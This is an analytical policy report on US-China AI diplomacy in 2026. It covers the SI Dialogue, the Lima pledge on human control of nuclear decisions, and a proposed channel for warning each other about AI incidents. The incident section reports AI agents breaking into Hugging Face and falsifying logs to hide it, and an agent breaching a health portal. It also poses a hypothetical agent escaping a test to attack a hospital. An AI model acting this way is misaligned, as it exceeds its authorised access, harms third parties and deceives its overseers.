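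The two governments differed on what to call the technology. According to the White House, they had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump had promoted at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about this, said Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected the US choice of term. Beijing kept "artificial intelligence" in its outcome document, and Xi used the same term in his appeal at Shenzhen two months later.

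American officials have less freedom to compromise on the word. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires the executive branch to replace "AI" with "SI", according to Nordangård in *Donald Trump and World Economic Forum are externalizing the Superintelligence*. His newsletter is a weak source by itself, but the same change appears on the White House website. The menu of priorities on its September fact sheet page includes "Lead the World in AI", while the menu on the page for its fact sheet on the November trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), includes "Lead the World in SI".

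The dialogue's name could matter at the next change of president. "Super intelligence" is so closely associated with Trump that a successor might drop both the term and the dialogue's American title. Beijing would not need to change its own title, and its officials could present later talks as a continuation of the same dialogue.

The administration also set a limit on the talks. In a post quoted by Stan, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China had argued in Geneva for global governance of AI through the UN. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI without settling this disagreement, which dates from their first meeting.

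### Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", and said they should harbour no illusions about their differences. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that "we have begun that important work" at Trump's direction.

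Testing before release is a more specific subject than any in the accounts of the Geneva talks. It is also close to what some Chinese specialists wanted. One scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China called a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow topics instead, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises based on AI risk scenarios, shared terminology and communication about incidents. Bessent's agenda included the technical exchanges and the communication about incidents.

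He said that Trump's meeting with Xi at Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, but the published results were limited. According to Xinhua, Xi called for stronger "communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks. Xinhua's account does not mention the dialogue or a meeting of officials on AI. The two presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for US–China relations, which could include the dialogue, though Xinhua does not say that it will.

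Trump said more in Washington the next day. He said the technology might be "too super", so he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". NPR's report on the trip called this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails. In Shenzhen, VOA reports, he had called the technology "almost completely good" but also said "we have to watch it".

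It is unclear whether the November round took place, since none of these accounts of the summit mentions it. Officials may have met privately, or planned to meet in the last days of the month. But in 2024 China's foreign ministry described the Geneva talks the day after they were held, naming the chairs and the agencies present. An unannounced round would therefore be less open than the Geneva talks, even if the discussion was better.

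In the trade channel, by contrast, the Board of Trade set up in May held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to China's Commerce Ministry, and an agricultural working group was due to meet soon after, The Straits Times reports. The board's job is to settle mutual tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Officials in the SI Dialogue had no comparable task to finish by a given date.

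### Continuation or new start?

| | Talks promised at Woodside | SI Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Both leaders backed talks; only Washington gave them a purpose | Both governments recorded an exchange on risks and benefits |
| US lead | National Security Council and State Department | Treasury Secretary |
| Chinese lead | Foreign ministry | Not clear from published accounts |
| Agenda | Views on AI risk, safety and governance | Risks and benefits; in Bessent's account also testing before release, human control and incident alerts |
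| Schedule | No date set at Woodside; one meeting six months later | Next exchange due in November 2026 |
| Published output | A separate account of the meeting from each government | Closely matching texts on the dialogue's creation; no known account of a November round |

The SI Dialogue is better described as a new start than as a continuation of the Geneva talks. Bessent called it new, and both governments wrote of establishing it. After August 2024, Beijing was looking forward to a second round of the intergovernmental dialogue that had opened in Geneva, but it did not count the 2026 talks as that round. Xiao wrote that the presidents had agreed in May to "initiate" a dialogue, although she also counted the May 2024 meeting as the last one before it.

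There is some evidence that the 2026 talks continued those of 2024. American officials spoke in May 2026 of reviving talks, the subject was largely the same, and the person who had advised the transition team saw the change as a belated acceptance of that advice. Beijing also kept AI on its list at Busan when Washington showed no interest. The 2024 talks may have helped officials agree quickly in 2026, though none has said so publicly.

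On the available evidence, the arrangements for talks did not survive the Biden administration, though the need for them remained. Officials credited the return of the talks to a new AI model, and none is reported to have mentioned a duty to honour what was agreed at Woodside. This weakens the case that leaders' promises bind their successors, since the talks might still be dormant without the new model. But talks that lapse can resume when both governments have their own reasons to talk.

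The new version has some advantages over the Geneva talks. An early analysis of those talks in China-US Focus, an online journal on relations between the two countries, suggested that future rounds might involve higher-level officials and defence departments. Higher-level officials now take part on the American side, but there is no sign yet that defence departments will.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Godek and Elmgren draw on the military maritime talks to argue that a dialogue lasts only if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow, and both sides see value in taking part. The SI Dialogue seems to meet the last condition. But it has no published calendar beyond one target date, and its scope of "risks and benefits" is very broad. Bessent's list is narrower, but it comes from his speech,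 not from the text both governments agreed on.

### In the hands of the trade negotiators

Moving the AI talks to the economic officials solves the problem that ended the first series, because Bessent and He already had reasons to speak and could raise AI without a separate invitation. The Americans who led in Geneva were a senior director and an acting envoy. Bessent is a cabinet member, so he is better placed to tell Chinese officials whether Trump will stand behind a proposal.

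The trade relationship also gives Beijing and Washington something to lose if they stop talking. A dialogue in which they only exchange opinions is easy to abandon, as happened in 2025.

The same connection exposes the AI talks to every tariff dispute. Washington has already suspended an export rule in exchange for Beijing suspending its controls on rare earths, and economic officials on either side could bargain with AI meetings in the same way. China could ask for looser chip controls in return for cooperation on safety, or Washington could postpone a round to show displeasure over soybeans. Beijing cancelled maritime meetings in 2022 for reasons unrelated to them.

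A second problem is expertise, because the Treasury does not test AI models. The government's centre for doing so belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Lutnick, has been in open conflict with Bessent over chip sales to China. If the United States and China are to exchange testing methods, Bessent will need Commerce to lend him the centre's staff. Commerce officials were in the Geneva delegation, so this would only restore an earlier arrangement. But it is unclear from published accounts of the SI Dialogue which agencies will support it.

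Asia Society's report argues that, in general, agencies have to be able to evaluate models, define thresholds, coordinate economic and security interests and authorise follow-up. Without these abilities, it argues, "leader-level endorsement produces a channel rather than a process". Durability depends more on these abilities than on the rank of the person in charge. Career staff with files and a standing task can brief a new secretary in 2029, while a channel that consists of Bessent's access to Trump will probably end when either of them leaves.

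Trump and Xi talk about the relationship in personal terms. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries were never going to have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". They expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so a tariff dispute could test the SI Dialogue two years before the next change of president.

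## The pledge to keep nuclear decisions under human control

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge is a single sentence and, unlike the AI talks, involved no meetings that could stop. Since Biden left office, neither government appears to have disowned it or repeated it in writing. What that silence means depends on how much the pledge covers and on whether Washington and Beijing have other reasons to keep it.

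### The decision and what leads up to it

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, explains that US doctrine divides command of nuclear forces into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to act. The Lima pledge covers deciding, but not the monitoring used to detect an attack, the planning that produces a president's options, or any software that recommends one of them.

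A program could mistake something in a satellite image for a missile launch, and a second program could use that result to draw up a response that the president has a few minutes to approve. If he approved it, nobody would have broken the pledge, because a human made the decision. Shanahan warns that leaders under this kind of pressure are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. He also worries about AI outside the nuclear system, such as a language model that an analyst uses to prepare an ordinary intelligence report, because a president may not know that AI shaped the report.

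AI could enter nuclear command systems in many places. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many other military networks feed into them or could. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions, but he thought AI was likely to enter the communications systems around those procedures within ten years.

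AI could also make nuclear war more likely without being used in either country's command system. The pledge does not cover using AI to track missile submarines, which are among the hardest nuclear forces to destroy. If one country could track the other's submarines this way, the other might fear losing its ability to retaliate and be more tempted to strike first.

### How Beijing came to agree

The United States had made a broader promise two years before Lima. In a 2022 working paper for a UN conference, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warnings and advice, which the Lima sentence leaves out. The paper did not mention AI. The United States later put similar words into a draft of its international declaration on military AI, but Shanahan notes that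 the published version does not refer to nuclear weapons.

In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that the United States "would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI", as Fox News reported. He asked China and Russia to make the same declaration, according to The Japan Times (2024).

China held back for six months, and *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) describes months of reported resistance to any nuclear arms talks. A short-lived round of official nuclear talks took place in November 2023, and the Geneva meeting on AI the following May was not thought to have covered nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. In July 2024, Beijing broke off talks on reducing nuclear risks, citing US arms sales to Taiwan, according to *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control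 in China* (Davenport, 2026). At a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul that September, China declined to endorse the resulting document, which called for human control in nuclear decisions.

After the Lima meeting, a reporter asked Sullivan about that refusal and how Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan wouldn't speak for the Chinese, but said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

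Beijing has not explained the change, but the terms probably made the change easier. The sentence set no limit on China's arsenal, which the Pentagon then expected to double to more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and it didn't require China to return to the nuclear talks it had just left. It was also narrower than the promise the three Western powers had made in 2022.

Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of either country handing control of its nuclear weapons to AI. He saw a long-term danger in having two nuclear powers with advanced AI that could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". He argued that they had to start with basic principles and build from there.

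He said arms control deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction means avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He classed the pledge as risk reduction and would not predict further steps. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement, he said, "No, obviously not", though he expected some of Biden's work to continue in the natural course of things.

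### Since January 2025

The closest Washington came to restating the pledge in 2025 was in testimony by General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. He told a Senate subcommittee in March that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", but that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability. In the passage Shanahan quotes, Cotton was describing American policy and did not mention China or Lima. His testimony also shows how the pledge can coexist with the growing use of AI, since a human can still make a decision that AI has helped speed up.

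Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the British think tank Chatham House suggested in *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) that the two presidents reaffirm the 2024 statement and then discuss how AI errors might escalate a crisis. It thought the topic promising because China had already ruled out discussing the size of its arsenal.

Trump brought up the size of nuclear arsenals with Xi. He told reporters on the flight home that they had discussed "denuclearization" and that he had received a very positive response, though he didn't want to say that anyone had committed. Davenport notes that the Chinese foreign minister's press statement did not mention nuclear arms control. Neither Trump nor Xi is reported to have raised the Lima pledge.

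Xi's statements have since been closer to the pledge's wording than Trump's. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's appeal at Shenzhen two months later used the same general terms, which could apply to chatbots or power grids as well as missiles.

The nearest American equivalent is Bessent's statement after Shenzhen that a human being should be involved in any major military operation. That would surely include a nuclear strike, the case Biden and Xi agreed on. But involvement is a weaker requirement than control. A person who presses a button when a machine advises it is involved in the decision, whereas control suggests the ability to refuse and some understanding of what is being refused.

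Bessent was also describing a conversation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, and that they have yet to decide which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. He argued that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions people must make.

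Neither leader cited Lima in his remarks. Officials may have mentioned the pledge privately or in a speech that drew little notice, but it was made between presidents, and at that level nobody seems to be using it.

### Two larger forums

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly took up the same subject with a much wider demand, in a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico led the work on it, according to fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025). The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

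The Assembly demanded human control and oversight over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including those that use AI. That would cover much of the warning and communications equipment that the Lima sentence leaves out. According to the United Nations, nine countries voted against the resolution, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China was not one of them, so it voted in favor, abstained or did not vote.

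The American vote on the UN resolution is poor evidence that Trump had abandoned human control of nuclear decisions, because a government can reject the resolution and keep its own rule. Britain and France voted the same way, though both had promised with Washington in 2022 to keep humans in charge. The resolution also opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and nuclear powers often object to texts that tie practical steps to disarmament.

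A second vote that autumn, on military AI more generally, is better evidence of a change. The United States supported a resolution on the subject in 2024 but voted against a new one in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Washington was objecting to international rules on military AI, not to the nuclear resolution, but the objection helps explain why Trump's officials would find a short understanding between two presidents easier to accept than anything negotiated at the UN.

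The General Assembly cannot bind its members on such matters. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the nuclear resolution as limited by great-power rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons, but still as a cautious move towards reducing risk.

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the declaration of the third summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending did. The American position had changed since the earlier summit in Seoul, whose document the United States endorsed under Biden and China did not.

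### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. Unlike the Lima readouts, it is a single text that the United States and China both put their names to. Its fourth and last point reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985. The three countries also say they will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

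The other three points cover UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum products, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) does not mention AI or human control over nuclear weapons, although Trump and Xi had discussed AI in their own meeting the same day.

The three governments have not explained the omission. Russia may be part of the reason, since a sentence on human control would have needed its agreement and it had not been at Lima. Dean's 2024 request had gone to Moscow as well as Beijing, and Russia voted against the UN resolution the following year. The drafters may equally have wanted only words that all three governments had used before, or nobody may have proposed such a sentence.

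The declaration's commitments are weak even on the points it includes. It sets no date for the nuclear dialogue and does not mention talks on cutting arsenals, which China has consistently rejected. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the sentence on nuclear war positive but said "we need much more than rhetoric".

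The promised dialogue could still be useful for the Lima pledge. Sullivan had placed the pledge under nuclear risk reduction, and the officials who handle nuclear questions are better equipped than Bessent's Treasury to discuss warning systems. Human control is also on Bessent's list of topics for the SI Dialogue. If both sets of talks take place, the participants in each could leave the matter to the other.

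| Text | What people are to control | Refers to AI? | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western working paper, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | No | United States, Britain and France |
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Only in the surrounding paragraph | United States and China, in separate readouts |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes | UN General Assembly, with the United States against |
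| Xi's appeal at Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI in general | Yes | China |
| Bessent's account, November 2026 | Military decisions made with AI, above all major operations | Yes | One US official, in an interview |
| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | Not covered | No | China, Russia and the United States, in one text |

### Rules that do not depend on Lima

American policy already required human control of nuclear decisions before Biden met Xi in Lima. The four relevant documents differ in how easily a president could change them.

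| Document | What it requires | Who can change it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision to start or end nuclear use | The president or the Pentagon | Biden's policy; Trump's administration published no review of its own in 2025 |
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024, and its framework | Agencies may not use AI to remove that human | The president | Unclear since January 2025 |
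| Defence authorisation act for 2025, signed December 2024 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including deliberate human action in carrying out the president's decisions | Congress | Law, but only as a statement of policy |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, updated January 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | The Pentagon | Still in use in early 2026 |

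The posture review and the memorandum are broader than the Lima pledge because they cover the information the president receives as well as his decision, but they are easy to undo. A posture review records the views of the administration that wrote it, and the Pentagon can depart from it without telling anyone. The memorandum grew out of Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked. In his own order on AI dominance, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. Public documents do not make clear what became of the memorandum's nuclear prohibition.

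Five weeks after Lima, Congress provided more durable protection through a provision of the annual defence act, which a president cannot revoke. The provision describes US policy but does not attach a penalty or cut off money. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and several House members introduced in 2023 would have barred the use of federal funds for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

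Pentagon policy has since moved towards using AI faster and with fewer conditions from suppliers. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy to make the military "AI-first" and told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which would prevent companies from forbidding uses that the law allows. The content of the law therefore matters more, and on nuclear command the law consists mostly of a statement of policy. Hegseth's strategy did not repeal the human-in-the-loop rule, and there is no sign that he wants a machine to launch missiles. But the pressure to adopt AI quickly will first affect planning and analysis, where the rules are weakest.

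No published Chinese law or military regulation appears to contain an equivalent of the American "in the loop" sentence. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, so the authority to use them rests with the top of the party. A paper Beijing submitted to a UN arms conference in December 2021 called for weapon systems to remain under human control, but this is a diplomatic position and does not show what rules China's own officers follow.

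China also maintains that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 its officials urged other powers to adopt the same policy. A country that would only retaliate can in principle wait until an attack is certain, which leaves time for people to think. But the Pentagon forecast that China would keep much of its arsenal at higher readiness by 2030. Forces that can launch quickly depend more on rapid warning, and AI is an obvious way to provide it.

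Without the Lima pledge, the United States would still have a statute and some policies of uncertain strength. China would have a command structure that concentrates authority in one man, and very little that outsiders could quote back to it. The pledge adds more on the Chinese side because it is the only known statement specifically about human control of nuclear use that Beijing has published alongside Washington.

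### A promise that costs nothing

One reason to expect the pledge to last is that neither country has to buy, dismantle or disclose anything to keep it. Leaders also have a personal reason to keep it, because human control over nuclear weapons means, in practice, their own control. A president who repudiated the pledge would alarm allies and voters and gain nothing. Trump has discarded many of Biden's AI policies, but he has had no reason to discard this one.

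The same facts also support the view that the pledge has little value. If both governments would have kept a person in charge anyway, the pledge has not changed what either of them does. Sullivan came close to conceding this when he ruled out any imminent risk. The pledge has lasted two years, but that is weak evidence that such promises are durable, because nothing has happened in that time to make it hard to keep.

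Even if the pledge restrains no one, it can affect what each side believes about the other. Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a country is reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising. Chatham House credits the 2024 statement with easing concern that the major powers might automate nuclear launches. That benefit depends on trust and fades if leaders stop mentioning the promise.

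The pledge would be harder to keep if human control began to seem dangerous to the country exercising it. This happened in the Soviet Union, which feared that an American first strike could kill its leaders before they ordered retaliation. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system that would let a small crew in a bunker give the order instead. Perimeter kept people in the system but moved the decision far down the chain of command. A government that feared losing its leaders and its submarines at once might be tempted to go further and give the decision to AI. Keeping the pledge would then mean giving up an option the government wanted, and officials who opposed the change could cite their government's own published statement.

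The two governments can act on the 2024 pledge only if they remember it, and the record since January 2025 is discouraging. Trump and Xi have talked about AI and about nuclear weapons, sometimes on the same day, but no published text connects the two. Repeating the pledge would be as easy as agreeing to it was, and would show that it belongs to the two governments rather than to Biden and Xi.

A wider pledge that covered warning and decision support would restrain military staffs, who want AI for those tasks, and each government would want to know how the other was keeping it. The United States accepted broader wording in its own pledge and in one shared with two allies, but voted against it at the UN. With China it obtained the narrow version. The part of the pledge most likely to last is the part both leaders would have insisted on for themselves, but AI is more likely to influence a nuclear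 decision through warnings and advice, which the pledge does not cover.

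## The channel for reporting AI incidents

During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Each published one sentence about it. The White House wrote that they had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese sentence, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints alongside it, is almost identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a four-sentence bulletin on the deal, gave no further detail.

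Neither government defined an incident, said which offices would run the channel or described what a message should contain. Berkowitz immediately pointed out that it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether "incident" covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The definition matters because counter-intelligence officers would handle a stolen model and financial regulators would handle a crash, so an office set up for one would be little use for the other.

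American officials have hinted at a narrower scope. Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, Stan reports. In November Bessent spoke of a direct channel for "serious incidents", according to The Straits Times. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he has also said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons capabilities reaching non-state groups. An alert line suits an event like a runaway agent, but weapons knowledge usually spreads too gradually for one.

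Progress since September has been slow. On 28 September China's Commerce Ministry named He Lifeng and Bessent as leaders of the AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gave the channel political sponsors, but the ministry did not name the people who would answer it. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. After the Shenzhen summit, the Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, The Straits Times reports, but neither government appears to have announced that the channel was open. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November and that officials were preparing its agenda and list of participants.

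### One accident, followed through the chain

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. He thought they would also need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators.

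Under that model, a company detects an incident and reports it to its own government. Officials check it against the agreed threshold, and a named office notifies the other country, which replies.

An American company could be testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, when a mistake in the test set-up lets it onto the open internet and it breaks into a Chinese hospital group's computers. A Chinese company's agent could do the same to an American hospital group. Agents built on models from the American company OpenAI have already caused similar incidents. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

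The chain could fail at detection, because the company may find out about an attack after its victim does. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In the example, the hospital's security staff could spend days investigating an intrusion from American servers before anyone in the United States knew it was an accident.

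No federal law appears to require the company to tell Washington once it knows. California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But those reports go to a state emergency office, and a break-in at a foreign hospital might not count as a critical safety incident under the law. A 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents covers operators of critical infrastructure that suffer attacks, not developers whose software carries them out.

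China's written rules are stricter. Since November 2025, its network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But these rules also seem to focus on damage to an operator's own network, so it may be unclear whether a Chinese company would have to report that its AI agent had broken into an American hospital's systems.

If the report did reach the right officials in Washington, they would have no agreed threshold to apply. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. Under Triolo's trigger, the United States would notify China as soon as it learned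 of the break-in. Under Chan's, it could wait until the agent had done serious damage, and by then Beijing might already suspect an attack. But if every unauthorised login counted, officials could receive so many trivial alerts that they stopped reading them.

Neither government has said which office would send the notice. Bessent could telephone He, but neither runs a department that investigates computer intrusions. A useful notice would give the time the agent escaped, the systems it reached, whether the company had stopped it, and the technical signs that would help the hospital recognise its activity. Those signs would help the hospital most, but they are the hardest for the sender to share because they could reveal an unpatched software flaw or something about how the model works.

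Chinese officials might not believe even a prompt and detailed notice, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considered a case in which agents got into sensitive infrastructure. He found it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway", according to The Straits Times. Beijing would want evidence and quick answers, and it would probably trust the sender more if earlier notices about minor incidents had proved accurate.

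Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The hospital case is an accident. The channel could also help if criminals had used an American model to attack the hospital, since both governments would want to find them. It would be much less useful if one of the governments had ordered the attack. Sisson also thinks communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. A technical office would therefore need a way to alert the two presidents and a rule for when to do so.

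### How much the rivalry allows

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubts that cooperation can go much further. He said the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most that the current relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes talks on cooperation harder. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

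McGuire's doubts apply more to some parts of the channel than others. The two governments could exchange contact details, a standard form and a list of reportable incidents without giving away any technology. But explaining how an agent escaped its safeguards could help a rival improve its own models or find weaknesses in the sender's. A simple alert system is therefore compatible with his view of the relationship, though joint investigation of incidents probably is not.

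American willingness to support the channel may also depend on which country seems to be ahead in AI. Chan told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the US lead gives him "more leeway" to approve talks on AI. A successor who believed China had caught up might be more suspicious of the channel, although accidents involving powerful Chinese AI agents would by then be a greater danger to the United States.

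### Earlier hotlines

Washington and Beijing have set up several direct lines, and their record is poor. The presidents' line dates from 1998. The following year, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo. Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, then China's president, to apologise, but Jiang did not take his call for several days.

People often cite the 2001 aircraft collision and the 2023 balloon episode as further evidence that Beijing doesn't answer calls in a crisis, and they are broadly right, though different things went wrong in each case.

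On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, and other American officials tried for hours to reach senior Chinese officials through ordinary diplomatic and military contacts. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, remarked that it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone in a crisis. George W. Bush does not appear to have tried the direct line between the two presidents, and the two defence ministries had no line of their own until 2008.

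By 2023 the United States and China had a secure line between their defence chiefs, but Beijing refused to use it after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February. The Pentagon said it had requested a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and that China had declined. China's defence ministry confirmed this a few days later, arguing that the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. The two governments were still in contact through other channels, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had spoken to Wang Yi by telephone the day before the balloon was shot down.

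The closest precedent for the AI channel is a hotline on cybercrime. Barack Obama and Xi agreed in September 2015 to hold ministerial talks on cybercrime twice a year and to set up a hotline for problems that arose with requests for help. After Trump took office in 2017, his officials moved the subject into a new law enforcement and cybersecurity dialogue, which met that October. The dialogue does not appear to have met again, so the arrangement survived the change of president but seems to have lapsed under Trump.

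General Mark Milley's calls to his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, bridged a handover better. Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called Li in October 2020 and again on 8 January 2021, two days after a mob stormed the US Capitol, and assured him that the United States was stable and was not about to attack. Milley stayed in his post when Biden took over, so Li could have dealt with the same person before and after. But when Beijing suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, it also cancelled talks between senior commanders, and talks between the two countries' top officers resumed only after the Woodside summit.

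These cases suggest that better telephones would not have solved the problem, because Chinese leaders sometimes withhold contact to show anger, and their officials may be reluctant to talk before the leadership has settled a position. A written AI alert, like the messages sent on the Washington–Moscow hotline, could avoid some of these obstacles. A duty officer can receive a warning about an escaped AI agent while ministers are refusing to speak, and the hospital's technicians can act on it without waiting for a political reply.

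### Keeping the line open after January 2029

Bessent will probably have left office before the next president is sworn in on 20 January 2029, so the channel needs staff who will stay. Triolo's technical staff could fill that role if they were career employees in an office that already worked around the clock. Both countries have national computer emergency teams, and adding foreign AI alerts to their duties would cost little. A new president could still close the channel, but would have to order staff to stop running it. The AI talks ended more easily because officials only had to avoid scheduling another meeting.

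An unused crisis line can be out of service for a year before anyone notices. If each office had to acknowledge a test message every week, each would know within days if the other stopped answering. Tests would also give staff practice with translation, time zones and the reporting form. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to.

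Chatham House proposed in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing discuss adding AI emergencies to their existing crisis-communication protocols and exercises. That would give the channel trained people and established procedures from the start. But Beijing has suspended military contacts over Taiwan before, and an AI line in the same system could be suspended too. Beijing might be less inclined to suspend a separate technical line between civilian offices, because doing so would be a weaker protest and would leave China's own networks without warnings. However, that line would be further from the leaders, whom Sisson would want alerted if an incident involved nuclear systems.

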